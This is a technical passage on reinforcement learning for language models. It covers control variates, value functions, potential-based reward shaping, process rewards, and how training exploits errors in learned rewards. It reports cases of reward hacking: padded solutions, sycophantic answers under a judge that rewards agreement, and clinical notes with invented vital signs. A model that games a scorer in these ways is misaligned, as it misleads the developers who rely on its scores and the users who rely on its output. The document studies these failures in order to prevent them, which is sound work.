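The bars denote averages over responses. If the developer chooses the checked responses at random, the bracket averages zero for any scorer, however bad, so behavior that merely fools the scorer gets no reinforcement on average. Adding the learned reward to the check gives no such protection, because the scorer's errors then become part of what the policy maximizes. However, the corrected update reinforces only passing the check, so it can't correct the check's mistakes or reward a useful step on a problem that the policy never solves.

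Robotics researchers have tested the idea with crude simulators in the role of the scorer. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) combines a few resource-intensive trials in an accurate environment with many in a crude one. When the crude average is known precisely, the correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the quantities used to compute the gradients in the two environments. To strengthen this correlation, the method pairs trials across the environments, starting both from the same state and using the same random numbers for the robot's actions.

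In simulated tasks with 20 random seeds per setting, their method was the only one tested that consistently improved on the accurate data alone when the crude data were harmless and the two environments did not differ too much. When the crude data were harmful, its performance fell the least. It could even work when the crude environment rewarded the opposite of the right behaviour, because a reliably wrong score is still informative and the weight can become negative.

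*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with the common practice of mixing simulated and real experience in a single objective. Mixing reduces noise but biases the policy toward the simulator's errors. In the paper's experiments, the correction matched or outperformed mixing. According to the paper's analysis, the simulator can't remove the noise caused by randomness in how the real environment responds to an action.

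The benefit shrinks as a predictor goes out of date. Ciosek and colleagues used low-precision arithmetic to predict the gradients of a small language model during ordinary text training. Combining 16 exact gradients with 332 fresh predictions gave an estimate about as precise as one from 16 times as many exact gradients. Early in training, when the model changed quickly, the predictions explained 98% of the variation at first but only 80% by the eighth step, and the multiplier averaged about seven. A scorer that lags behind a changing policy would become less useful in the same way. With a control variate, an outdated predictor makes the estimate noisier but leaves its average direction correct.

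Even when checking is free, a learned prediction can make updates less noisy. A baseline, the predicted reward that training subtracts from the actual one, is a control variate. Subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one and the gradient of the log-probability therefore averages zero over the policy's responses. The developer needs no unchecked responses to estimate the correction's average, which is known to be zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that changes the average update can lead the policy to a worse result.

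GRPO uses the group average for this purpose, without a learned model. The average is a rough estimate when there are few responses per prompt. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, improve it by moving each prompt's average toward the average across prompts. They report less noisy gradients and more stable training without extra computation. A learned predictor is worth its added computation only if it works better than this adjusted average.

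Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, extend the baseline to the tokens of a response. Their critic predicts the chance of success $b(x)$ at the start and the change $\hat A_t$ that each token $t$ brings. They force the predicted changes to average zero over the tokens that the policy might have chosen, which they can do exactly because they know the policy's probabilities. For the first token, $a_0$, the update is

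$$\Big(V - b(x) - \sum_t \hat A_t\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_0\mid x) \;+\; \sum_a \hat A(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

The bracket removes the part of the result that the critic accounts for. The second term restores the first token's contribution, calculated over every token the policy could have chosen. Suppose a response with a predicted success chance of 0.5 succeeds, and the critic attributes 0.1 of the 0.5 improvement to the first token and the other 0.4 to later ones. An ordinary baseline would multiply the first token's gradient by 0.5. Here the bracket is zero, so the later tokens' chance contribution no longer affects the first token's update.

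Errors in the critic make this update noisier without biasing it, and the extra noise is small if the critic predicts final results well. In math training with policies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the method was competitive with a variant of GRPO after only 100 updates. This variant doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, a step that can introduce bias.

However, the saving is measured only in policy updates. The critic had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the policies, and it first learned from about 8.2 million checked responses, ten times as many as the policy generated during those 100 updates. This initial training plays the same role as the large earlier trial of Baker and colleagues, and it requires few additional resources only if the developer already has the responses or can reuse the critic.

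## Learned rewards as a way to assign credit to intermediate steps

A check gives one result for a solution that may contain hundreds of steps. GRPO applies that result equally to every step, so a right answer reinforces any detours in the solution, and a wrong answer discourages the sound steps before the mistake. These errors average out slowly over many responses, because sound steps appear more often in right solutions. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a developer needs about 800 responses with the step and 800 without it before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error.

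Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A learned reward could ease it by estimating a solution's prospects at each point along the way. The quantity to estimate is the value function,

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid s\,]$$

where $s$ is the state, a description of the situation after some number of steps, and $V$ is the result of the check at the end. The value depends on which policy continues from the state, since a strong policy can rescue a start that a weak one can't.

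### The value function as a surrogate endpoint

Monte Carlo estimation and temporal-difference learning are the two basic ways to estimate a value function from past attempts. Monte Carlo estimation averages the final results of all attempts that passed through a state. Temporal-difference learning fits the value of each state to the average value of the states that came next, and uses the final result directly only at the last step. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, observe that this makes the value of an intermediate state a surrogate, in Prentice's sense, for the final result.

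In their example, a seller tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors either leave or click through to a checkout page, which is the same for every version, and a small fraction of those who click complete a purchase. Suppose that each version gets 10,000 visitors, that 5% of them click, and that 4% of those who click buy. Each version then produces about 500 clicks and 20 sales. The Monte Carlo estimate of a version's sales rate is its own sales divided by its own visitors, with a relative standard error of

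$$\sqrt{\frac{0.998}{20}} \approx 22\%$$

Temporal-difference learning multiplies the version's own click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, estimated from the 50,000 clicks and 2,000 sales of all versions together. The relative standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95}{500} + \frac{0.96}{2000}} \approx 4.9\%$$

To get the same precision from Monte Carlo estimation, the seller would need about 21 times as many visitors.

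The gain depends on the Prentice criterion, which here means that once a visitor has clicked (the surrogate), the chance of a purchase must not depend on which page the visitor saw (the treatment). If one version of the page promises a discount that doesn't exist, 8% of its visitors might click but only 2% of those buy. Its true sales rate would be 0.16%, below the 0.20% of the others, but the pooled method would estimate about 0.32% and rank it first. Monte Carlo estimation could also get the ranking wrong, because it would compare about 16 sales with about 20. More visitors would correct that mistake, but the pooled method would still rank the misleading page first.

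### How much pooling helps

For a state $s$ and a later state $s'$, let $C(s,s')$ be the share of visits to $s'$ that come from attempts which had already passed through $s$. Cheikhi and Russo average this share over the later states:

$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} w_s(s')\, C(s,s')$$

The weight $w_s(s')$ is proportional to the product of how often attempts from $s$ visit $s'$ and the variance that the next move from $s'$ adds to the result. Cheikhi and Russo call $C(s)$ the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient and prove that, in large samples, it equals the mean squared error of temporal-difference learning divided by that of Monte Carlo estimation.

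In the web-page example, 96.2% of the variance arises at checkout, where each version accounts for one visit in a hundred. The other 3.8% arises on the page, where there is nothing to pool. The coefficient is $0.962 \times 0.01 + 0.038 \times 1 \approx 0.048$, which is the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

Assigning credit requires differences between values, and the gain is often larger for these than for single values. All versions of the page share one estimate of the purchase rate at checkout, so an error in that estimate can't change which version ranks higher. More generally, once attempts from two states reach a common state, what happens afterwards doesn't affect the comparison. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the mean squared error of a temporal-difference estimate grows at most in proportion to the expected time until the two paths cross, whereas the Monte Carlo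 error grows with the full length of the attempts. In their simulation of a 120-step process with five possible states at each step, temporal-difference learning reduced the error about fivefold for single values and up to a hundredfold for a difference.

Pooling can also make it practical to estimate the chance of a rare success. Suppose a task has ten stages and an attempt passes each with probability 1/4, so about one attempt in a million succeeds. Ten thousand complete attempts would almost certainly contain no success. If a developer could instead start 1,000 attempts at each stage, they could estimate each stage's passing rate with a relative error of about 5.5%, and the overall success rate with a relative error of about 17%. Cheng and Weare (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. In the processes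 they study, the amount of data needed for Monte Carlo estimation can grow exponentially with the number of states, while temporal-difference learning needs only polynomially many observations. Their proof assumes that the data include attempts starting from every state.

### Why texts have little to pool

For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a state again, even if they later contain the same equations. Every response that reaches a given state has passed through the same earlier states, so $C(s)$ is exactly 1, and temporal-difference learning on separate texts is no better than Monte Carlo estimation. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the seller would lose the benefit in the same way if the checkout state recorded which version the visitor had seen.

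Any gain must therefore come from a learned model that gives similar texts similar values. Emadi (2026) notes in *The Critical Horizon* that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" express the same mathematical content in different words. A scorer that treats them alike pools the results of all solutions that reach this point, much as the seller pools clicks at checkout.

The same generalization causes the errors. Suppose two solutions both reach $x = 5$, but one dropped a condition earlier that rules this value out. If the scorer gives both the same value, it overrates the faulty one, just as the pooled method overrated the page with the false discount. A scorer that distinguished solutions by every detail would avoid this mistake, but it could not pool anything across them. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a system should learn which details to ignore.

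### Rewarding the change in estimated value

A developer who has value estimates must still turn them into rewards, and extra rewards can easily change what a system learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding toward a goal but not penalized for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

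Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. They assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward a step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, equal to 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With $\gamma = 1$, riding in a circle earns nothing, because the gains and losses cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential, and that other kinds of added reward may not unless the task meets further assumptions. An estimate of the value function is a natural choice of potential.

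The end of an attempt needs special treatment, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed. Over $H$ steps with $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same for every response to a prompt, but the final potential depends on what the policy did. In Grześ's counterexample, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The added rewards make the zero-reward ending look better. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends fixes this.

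Suppose a solution's estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and the third step gives a wrong answer.

| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Step's own credit | Own and later credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 3 (wrong answer) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The steps' own credits sum to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.5). If the answer had been right, the third step would have earned $1 - 0.2 = +0.8$, and the total would have been +0.5. The intermediate estimates cancel in both cases, so a policy can't raise its total by inflating them.

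This protection also limits what the scorer can contribute. If a developer adds up the credits over the whole response and passes the total to GRPO, the starting value cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, and the scorer has no influence. If each step instead gets its own credit plus all later credit, as in the last column, the potential acts as a baseline, which makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. Wiewiora (2011) proved a related result, that for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial value estimates.

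A developer can remove more noise by giving each step only its own credit. The first step gets +0.3 and is no longer penalized for the second step's error. If the true chance of success after the first step is 0.8, the other method would also give that step +0.3 on average, since 80% of continuations would give it +0.5 and 20% would give it −0.5. But if the true chance is only 0.4, the average would be −0.1, and a credit of +0.3 reinforces a harmful step. The added precision again depends on the surrogate being right, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not protect against the surrogate's errors here.

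Recent work on language models mostly falls outside the theorem's conditions. *TACO* (2026) trains a model to use tools, using a potential based on whether a trial answer from the current state is right. Its method applies the credit to groups of whole attempts, and the trial answer only approximates the value, so the paper presents the theorem only as support for the form of the reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also treats a potential based on the true value as an ideal and claims no guarantee.

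*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But it sets the potential to zero at the start and not at the end, so the added rewards sum to the learned score of the finished response. This amounts to adding an ordinary learned reward, which can change the optimal policy according to Grześ's analysis. Retraining the scorer during a run is less of a problem, because the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

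### Why adding up raw step scores goes wrong

A simpler scheme adds up the scores of all the steps. Suppose a correct solution has five steps that each score 0.9. It earns 5.5, including 1 point for passing the check. A wrong solution with twelve steps that each score 0.6 earns 7.2, even if most of those steps only restate the problem. The policy would learn to pad its solutions. Under potential-based rewards, a restatement that leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged earns nothing.

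*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that language models write for other learning systems, where a bonus at every step can favour longer attempts or lead the system to delay finishing a task. Giving the bonus only once, when the system reaches a milestone, stops it from accumulating but can still change which attempt gets more reward.

Adding up raw scores can favour the worse method even when every solution has the same number of steps. Suppose that every solution has two steps and that the score after each step is a weak policy's chance of success from there. A routine method scores 0.6 after each step. A better method scores only 0.1 after the first step, because the weak policy rarely finds the right continuation, and 1 after the right second step. The raw scores sum to 1.2 for the routine method and 1.1 for the better one, so the method that fails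 40% of the time ranks higher. If the weak policy's chance of success is 0.3 at the start, the changes in that chance sum to 0.3 for the routine method and 0.7 for the better one, which ranks them correctly.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves two general results about rewarding intermediate steps. The first is that any policy's advantage, meaning how much a step changes that policy's chance of success, is a valid process reward, because maximizing the sum of advantages also maximizes the original reward. The second is that if a developer instead rewards each step with the chance of success after it, the resulting policy can fall short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. Many process reward models for language models estimate this chance of success.

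Scoring steps for correctness has a further weakness when a single error ruins the solution. Emadi considers a process of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. Emadi suggests starting with the sum of the step scores, which is easier to learn from, and then, as the policy improves, moving toward requiring every step to be correct.

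### Whether step labels make learning easier

Developers can also obtain a separate label for each step, from experts or from a program that verifies proofs. Theorists disagree about how much such labels reduce the data needed for training. Jia and colleagues proved that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Their method finds step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then gives these to an algorithm designed for step rewards. With $N$ recorded attempts of $H$ steps, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order

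$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data.

For text, the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ can be very large. Suppose that the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the 20 steps of a particular solution. $C_{\text{sa}}$ could still be small if many solutions passed through the same states, but the last state of a text contains the whole solution, which the new policy is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to write. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that generate text token by token. The same coefficient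 appears in standard guarantees for learning from step rewards, so both guarantees that the theorem compares are very weak for text.

Emadi therefore argues that long reasoning falls outside the theorem's conditions. In Emadi's model, the signal that connects a step to the outcome shrinks by a factor $\eta$ with every later step. Emadi's numerical examples correspond to a simple rule for how far back from the end $n$ outcomes can still distinguish good steps from bad:

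$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\,\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Here $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the signal before it shrinks. With 10,000 outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the limit is about 47 steps, and reaching ten steps further back would take about five times as many outcomes. Value networks trained on outcomes often give nearly the same prediction for all early steps. Emadi argues that this may be the best prediction the data allow, so a better network would not fix it.

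A weak signal about an early step may not be a serious loss, because a step that hardly affects the outcome makes little difference to the current policy's success. The loss matters when the step would help a better policy, for example by starting a sound approach that the current policy can't yet finish. Labeling the step itself could preserve such an approach, which outcomes from the current policy could not do.

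Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that a policy that must explore while it learns can feasibly learn from outcomes alone when a limited set of data can cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes alone grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while learning from step rewards takes only about the square of that number. They also warn against fitting a reward model separately and then using it to guide exploration. In the worst case, the policy stays where it collects no data that would correct the model, and it never learns the task.

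*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies a narrower task, learning to recognize whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. It compares labeling every step with labeling only the final answer, given the same number of examples. Step labels give the learner more information per example but take more work. In the paper's example of an assistant for regulatory compliance, an expert or a process reward model must judge 12 steps of legal reasoning instead of one verdict. If every judgment cost the same and producing the solutions cost little, step labels would save money only if they reduced the number of examples more than twelvefold.

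Complete correct solutions are more informative than scores. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of simple text generators, the number of full reasoning chains needed to learn doesn't grow with the length of the chains. A learned reward only grades what the policy writes, so it doesn't provide this benefit.

Outcome labels can also teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on a solution. If its verdicts are accurate and outcomes depend closely on whether the steps are correct, the written reasoning must contain information about the steps. The argument weakens if the verdicts are still inaccurate after training, or if solutions with incorrect steps often reach the right answer.

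### Measuring progress with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a process reward should measure progress, the change in the chance of success that a step brings. They also ask whose chance of success it should be. Using the policy's own adds nothing, because a standard policy gradient already credits each step with the policy's own advantage. They therefore measure progress under a second policy, called the prover, and credit each step with

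$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the policy $\pi$ succeeds after taking step $a$ in state $s$, $A^{\mu}$ is the progress the step brings for the prover $\mu$, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

A very weak prover shows no progress anywhere because it fails from almost every state, while a very strong one succeeds from almost every state, even after the policy has merely restated the question. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's chance of success instead of its progress, the trained policies only rephrased the question. They recommend a prover that makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table gives the progress, in percentage points, that such provers would register for two steps.

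| Policy's chance before and after the step | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 10% | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 30% → 50% | 20 | 18 | 0.001 |

With four attempts, the prover makes progress on the hard problem easier to detect, and progress on the easier problem is still detectable. With 32, the states on the easier problem are hard to tell apart. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from an update grows as the prover's progress varies more among the steps the policy might take, and shrinks as the prover and the policy agree less about which steps are good. A prover can do well on both measures even if it is weaker than the policy. When they used progress to guide a 27-billion-parameter model's search for solutions, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

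The prover's progress rewards are potential-based, so over a whole response they add up to the outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start. If each step also received credit for later progress, the prover would on average have no effect on the direction of the update. Setlur and colleagues give the prover influence by crediting each step only for its own progress, so training can reinforce a good first step even if the policy then fails. This encourages exploration but gives up the exact guarantee. Training may reinforce a step toward a method that the prover can finish but the policy never masters.

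The new information comes from checking other continuations. To estimate progress, Setlur and colleagues have the prover finish partial solutions many times and check the answers. Near a 50% success rate, measuring progress with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points would take about 800 continuations before the step and 800 after it, which is too much computation to repeat for every step of every response. They instead train a model on many partial solutions to predict the results. When compute was limited, covering more solutions with fewer continuations of each worked best. With more compute, reducing the noise in each estimate helped more. They report faster learning and higher accuracy than with an outcome reward alone, although the model was trained on the prover's solutions and had to score those of a policy that kept changing.

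## How training exploits the errors of a learned reward

Training changes the policy's outputs and favours those that the learned reward mistakenly scores high. A learned reward can therefore be accurate on ordinary outputs and still be unsafe to use for training.

### How a rare error takes over

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. A policy mostly produces good outputs, whose true reward is 0, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it produces a bad one, whose true reward is −1. A judge model scores the good outputs correctly but gives the bad ones a higher score, $m > 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1$, the judge is off by 2 on one output in a thousand and right on the rest, so its mean squared error is $0.001 \times 2^2 = 0.004$. A developer who inspects 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones, in which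 case the judge looks perfect.

Training usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. If the penalty has weight $1/\beta$, the ideal result multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the total to one. A larger $\beta$ means more optimization pressure. The share of bad outputs becomes

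$$\frac{\varepsilon\, e^{\beta m}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\, e^{\beta m}}$$

The share of bad outputs rises from 0.1% to about 13% at $\beta = 5$, half at $\beta \approx 6.9$, and 96% at $\beta = 10$. Rarity gives little protection, because the $\beta$ at which bad outputs reach half grows only with the logarithm of how rare they were at the start. If they had started a thousand times rarer, doubling $\beta$ from 6.9 would still bring them to about half.

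It matters more whether good outputs can score as high as the overrated bad ones. If a tenth of the good outputs also deserved and received a score of 1, training would favour them equally, and the bad share would never exceed 1%. A learned reward that predicts the result of a check gives right answers a score near 1, and a wrong answer can hardly score higher. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the policy rarely solves, where few right answers compete with an overrated wrong one.

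### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who can pay experts to label a few outputs and who uses the labels to correct the judge before training. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the corrected judge, and $q$ the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. Let $\pi_h$ and $\pi_r$ be the policies that result from training on $h$ and on $r$, and let $J$ be a policy's average true reward minus its drift penalty. The loss from training on the judge is at most

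$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \text{Var}_q(h-r)$$

The variance measures the error that remains on outputs like the labelled ones. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of any output's probability under $\pi_h$, $\pi_r$ or a policy between them to its probability under $q$. For the uncorrected judge at $\beta = 10$, with $q$ equal to the starting policy, the variance is only 0.004, but $C$ is about 957 because training raises the probability of bad outputs from 0.001 to 0.957. The resulting bound of about 19 is loose, since the actual loss is 1.6, but it shows why a small average error can lead to a large loss.

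Dandapanthula and colleagues also suggest labelling the outputs that training could make common. If the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a known distance of the current judge, the best sampling distribution $q$ gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within that distance. They call this envelope sampling. In practice, a developer trains a trial policy on the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps rarer outputs more often than common ones. The researchers concede that developers usually can't verify the assumed distance.

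If there are $K$ kinds of bad output and each label corrects only its own output, labelling the starting policy's outputs takes on the order of $(K/\varepsilon)\log K$ labels, while envelope sampling takes on the order of $K \log K$. No other choice of outputs needs substantially fewer.

In a test of this prediction, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. It could give only the right answer or the user's. Before training, it was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. Training on a judge that rewards agreement with the user would raise this to 37.7% at $\beta = 4$. After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labels had gone to right answers. Envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from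 the starting model. The researchers calculated the trained policies from the exponential formula, so the experiment tests only the choice of which answers to label.

A second experiment actually trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge's rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. A stronger model rewrote the rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the starting model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%, and rated quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and rated quality was 0.658. Eight labels could be enough because a new rubric corrects the scoring of a whole class of notes at once. The benefit was almost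 entirely in avoiding damage, since quality barely rose above its starting level. The quality ratings came from another language model rather than physicians.

### Over-optimization and limits on drift

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization of a learned reward in 2022. According to *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), they found that training with PPO on a learned reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it, while the learned reward keeps improving.

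Sahoo and Shenk used a handwritten proxy that rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length on yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2% despite a penalty on drift. The responses grew until they hit the 256-token limit, so the share that contained a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. A check on the final answer would have counteracted this failure, because a response without an answer would not pass it.

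In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain when limits on drift can help. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward when a base policy is followed, and call it hackable if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In their traffic simulation, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times when people drive normally. When training rewarded average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but stranded everyone behind them.

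For a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is $\rho$, they prove that

$$\Delta h \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta S - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta h$ and $\Delta S$ are the changes in the average true reward and the average proxy, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is another measure of drift. To calculate it, we average how many times likelier each output has become, over the new policy's outputs, and subtract 1. The table shows the bound for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, when training keeps only the highest-scoring part of the base policy's outputs.

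| Outputs kept | Gain on the proxy | $\chi^2$ | Lower bound on the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 |

In the last row, the bound no longer rules out harm. The true gain could still be large, and would be about 2.4 if the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal. But a scorer whose few errors all lie among its top scores could also have a correlation of 0.9.

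Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. They tested both penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered that reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while the KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the chi-squared penalty to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation across random seeds.

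In theory, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence can differ enormously. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not exponentially rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. For example, if the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, a policy that makes it exceed a million in one response out of 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence is 100 million.

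Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that seemed to have light tails, although both were small and are now old. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Scores confined between 0 and 1, like those in the example with 96% bad outputs, cannot have heavy tails. But the errors in that example were far from independent of the true reward, because the judge was wrong only about bad outputs.

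In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between score and goal disappears among the selected outputs. In their other example, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is low, and the same selection drives the goal to its minimum. A developer therefore needs to know where a scorer's errors occur as well as how large they are.

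### When a correction moves the error

Correcting a known bias in a reward model can shift optimization pressure to another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a reward model's scores and added a length penalty, a common remedy for reward models that favour long answers. The responses became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Brevity itself may explain part of the change, since short answers leave less room for hedging and for working things out, but the reward model's scores did not prevent it.

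Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test outputs can show whether a correction succeeded, moved the problem elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every output in the set, because two corrected scorers can give the same scores to all those outputs and different scores to the ones that training will produce. Of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed, none reported enough evidence to rule out both a moved problem and an overcorrection. They recommend optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the policies' outputs. One round of envelope sampling may not be enough either, because its trial policy reveals only the errors that the old judge rewards.

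### What a check protects against

Now add a check to the example with the judge. The reward becomes $V + \lambda S$, where $V$ is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, $S$ is the judge's score, and $\lambda$ is its weight. If bad outputs fail the check, each loses 1 point there and gains $\lambda m$ from the judge. Their share after training is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, e^{\beta(\lambda m-1)}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\, e^{\beta(\lambda m-1)}}$$

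Bad outputs become rarer as long as the weighted overrating, $\lambda m$, is smaller than the check's penalty of 1. At $\beta = 10$ and $m = 1$, a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces their share to about seven in a million, while a weight of 1.5 raises it to 13%. If a test suite catches the fault only 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.3, so $\lambda m$ has to stay below 0.3.

If the check never catches the fault, as when insecure code passes its tests, there is no penalty and the exponent is $\beta\lambda m$. Any positive weight $\lambda$ then rewards the fault, and a small weight only delays its spread as $\beta$ grows. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bad share reaches 13% at $\beta = 50$ and 96% at $\beta = 100$.

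### How normalization removes the weight

These conditions assume that training maximizes the average reward as it stands. GRPO's normalization can remove the weight altogether, as the earlier example with four wrong responses showed. If every response in a group has the same check result $V$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{(V+\lambda S_i)-(V+\lambda \bar S)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(S)} = \frac{S_i-\bar S}{\text{std}(S)}$$

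Both $V$ and $\lambda$ cancel, so the learned reward affects the advantages at full strength. Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive this in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* for groups in which every response passes. The same algebra applies when every response fails, if the score still counts. Four responses with scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 0.01. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it matters only if the weighted scores are almost identical.

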